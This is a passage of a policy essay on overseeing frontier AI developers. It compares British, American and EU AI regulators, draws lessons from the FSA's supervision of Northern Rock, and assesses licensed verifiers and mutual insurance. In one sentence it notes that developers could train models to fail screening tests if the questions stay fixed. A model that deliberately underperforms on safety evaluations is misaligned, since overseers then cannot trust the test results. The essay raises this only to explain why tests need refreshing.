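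The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't order a developer to do anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the frontier companies is legally obliged to listen to the American centre. The US government did restrict models in 2026, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days beforehand, but its findings apparently had little influence on the decision. The US government can therefore restrict business, but it doesn't reliably base those restrictions on its experts' judgement.

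Expert supervisors are scarce everywhere, though least so in Britain. The British institute had about 100 employees in May 2026. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's annual budget at about £66m, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120m in October. The EU's AI Office has only around 35 people supervising the most powerful models, and it hires slowly because its fixed pay scales can't match private salaries, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The hypothetical review of 40 safety cases would occupy more than half of that team.

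The American centre received $10m in 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20m a year, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100m. Transformer reports that the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington but less than a third of the British institute's staff.

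The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its independence is in doubt. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to answer informally to one of its own offices. The centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

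An AI regulator therefore meets at most two of the six conditions, and no government meets both in full. Britain has the most experts but no power to restrict a developer, while the EU has that power but few experts. Most of the leading developers are American, but the American centre has a small staff and no powers of its own.

### What went wrong at Northern Rock

Principle-based oversight has failed in Britain under supervisors who had ample powers. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks and insurers from 2001 to 2013, had a long rulebook as well as 11 short principles. In 2007 it announced that it would rely more on principles and outcomes. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers. Those markets stopped lending in August 2007, and in September customers queued to withdraw their savings. The government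 nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The FSA's internal auditors published their review of its supervision of Northern Rock a month later. They found that supervisors had not engaged enough with the bank, managers had not checked the supervisors' work properly, and the FSA had assigned too few people, who had not made full use of the information they had. Although the FSA had recognised the bank's materiality by classing it as a high-impact firm, it allowed 36 months between full assessments, the longest interval available, and gave the bank no programme for reducing its risks.

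The auditors blamed how supervisors had applied the FSA's framework, not the use of principles. That conclusion is somewhat suspect because the FSA was reviewing itself and had just committed to relying more on principles. Hector Sants, its chief executive, called the supervision unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

The Turner Review of March 2009, by the FSA's new chairman, Adair Turner, put more of the blame on the FSA's philosophy. The FSA had believed that markets would largely correct themselves and that a firm's own board was best placed to manage its risks. Its supervisors had therefore checked whether firms had suitable systems and processes, but seldom challenged their business models. They had also paid too little attention to risks across the whole financial system.

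This criticism is relevant to principles, because a regulator that lets firms decide how to achieve an outcome can easily end up trusting that they have achieved it. But Turner also found serious faults in detailed rules. International capital rules had required too little capital for trading, and regulators had neglected liquidity. Northern Rock had met its capital requirements. In June 2007, the FSA approved the bank's use of its own risk models under new capital rules, and this approval allowed the bank to plan a higher dividend.

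Turner recommended more intrusive supervision and stricter capital and liquidity rules. That month, Sants remarked that a principle-based approach doesn't work with people who have no principles. Both men wanted supervisors to question firms' decisions as well as their procedures. In AI, that would mean asking why a developer thinks its model is safe to release, not only whether it has a testing policy and a committee.

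Neither more principles nor more rules would have made up for the FSA's 36-month gap between assessments. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors later failed even though they had a much more detailed rulebook. An AI regulator could repeat the FSA's mistake if it set a high expected level of evaluation for a developer but had no staff free to examine the developer's tests.

### Objections to giving the regulator discretion

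Developers may complain that they can't tell what a principle requires until the regulator says they have broken it. A maturity matrix with examples gives them some guidance, and the regulator could publish the reasons for its decisions, but neither removes the problem completely. Insurers still found Lloyd's claims principle unclear after a full trial year. It would be fairer for the regulator to first warn a developer that misreads the principle, telling it in writing what is expected, and to fine it only if it ignores the warning. The public would bear some risk in the meantime, so the regulator would still need the power to stop a dangerous release at once.

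A more serious danger is that a regulator with discretion comes to share the views of the firms it supervises. Schuett and colleagues recommend a collaborative relationship with developers, who have most of the expertise, but warn about capture by the industry. There are only about ten developers, so supervisors will meet the same people repeatedly and may hope to work for them later. Rules don't solve this, since industry can also dominate the bodies that write standards, but outsiders can notice a weak rule more easily than a series of lenient judgements.

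Politicians can capture a regulator too. According to Transformer, the White House removed the American centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. In June 2026, the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. A regulator with secure funding and a duty to publish would be harder for politicians or developers to capture. Without that duty, outsiders can't tell whether a lenient decision reflects good evidence or private pressure.

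Discretion can also favour established firms, which know the supervisors, can afford lawyers and have a record of compliance that newcomers lack. If supervisors learn what good evaluation looks like from the leading developers, they may distrust a start-up's cheaper new method. Principles still allow the start-up to use that method, whereas a rule that prescribed the leaders' methods would forbid it. Rules that are expensive to follow can exclude newcomers just as effectively as discretion can. The regulator could check for bias towards established firms by having some staff assess a sample of test records without knowing which developer produced them.

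The last objection is that such a scheme requires too little of small developers. This is true if size determines materiality. Measuring materiality by capability instead solves most of the problem, but only if every developer must run the screening tests.

The screening tests are better suited to rules than the rest of the scheme. They are cheap to run and can be the same for every developer, and a small firm can follow instructions more easily than it can interpret a principle. The regulator could therefore prescribe these tests in detail and reserve principles for developers whose models exceed the screening scores, which would also save its experts for the cases that need judgement. The regulator would have to replace the test questions regularly, because developers would otherwise train their models to fail them.

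### Private verifiers and insurers as judges

If public regulators can't hire enough experts, governments could rely on the judgement of private organisations. Some proposals would have the state set safety outcomes and license independent verifiers, which would compete to certify that developers meet those outcomes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them from liability.

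Verifiers can pay market salaries, and competition may push them to find better tests. But in most of these proposals the developer chooses and pays its verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that auditors have. AI Frontiers regards this as a key flaw. A regulator could reduce the conflict by assigning verifiers to developers and collecting the fees itself, though verifiers would then have less reason to compete.

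AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that the insurer risks its own money when it judges a developer to be safe. Insurance is most useful where a developer can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer with $2m in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $5bn of damage. The expected damage is $50m, but the developer can't lose more than $2m, so its expected loss is only $20,000. A safeguard that costs $1m and reduces the chance to 0.1% would prevent $45m of expected damage but reduce the developer's expected loss by $18,000.

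If the law required the developer to carry $1bn of cover, the safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout from $10m to $1m. The insurer could therefore offer a much lower premium to a developer that added the safeguard, or refuse to cover one that didn't. It would also want to see good evaluations before setting the price. The required cover would rise with the damage a model could do, so compulsory insurance is another way to match the burden to materiality.

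Insurance can also make developers less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Trout examines when insurers still reduce harm. They have sometimes audited companies, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to work best when a single specialised insurer covers a few major developers for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, this insurer would be a mutual, owned by its customers. The law would have to require developers to have this cover, and forbid each of them from setting up its own insurer to provide it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but says it did not fund the research.

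A mutual would give AI developers something like Lloyd's central fund. If one member caused a disaster, the others would pay for part of it, so each would have a reason to care how the rest test their models.

| | Regulator's own staff | Licensed verifier | Mutual insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the judge | The law | Usually the developer | The law, if there is only one mutual |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The developer | Its members, through premiums |
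| What the judge loses by being too lenient | Reputation | Possibly its licence | Its own capital |
| Main weakness | Too few experts | Wants the developer's business | Little data for setting prices |

The insurer's weaknesses are serious. It would have no better loss data than the regulator, so its first premiums would partly be guesses. It would also have no incentive to prevent damage beyond the limit of its cover, which in the example would leave $4bn unpaid. And it would pay only if the developer were liable, which may be hard to prove if a criminal used several models in an attack. Trout finds that insurance works best where the law makes one party liable without proof of fault, but few AI developers operate under such a law today.

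Verifiers and a mutual could do testing that a small public agency has no time for, but neither is well placed to stop a release that threatens people outside the contract. The state would also have to license the verifiers or approve the mutual, and check a sample of their work. If each check took a tenth of the time of a full review, the 40 hypothetical safety cases would need about two full-time specialists instead of 22.
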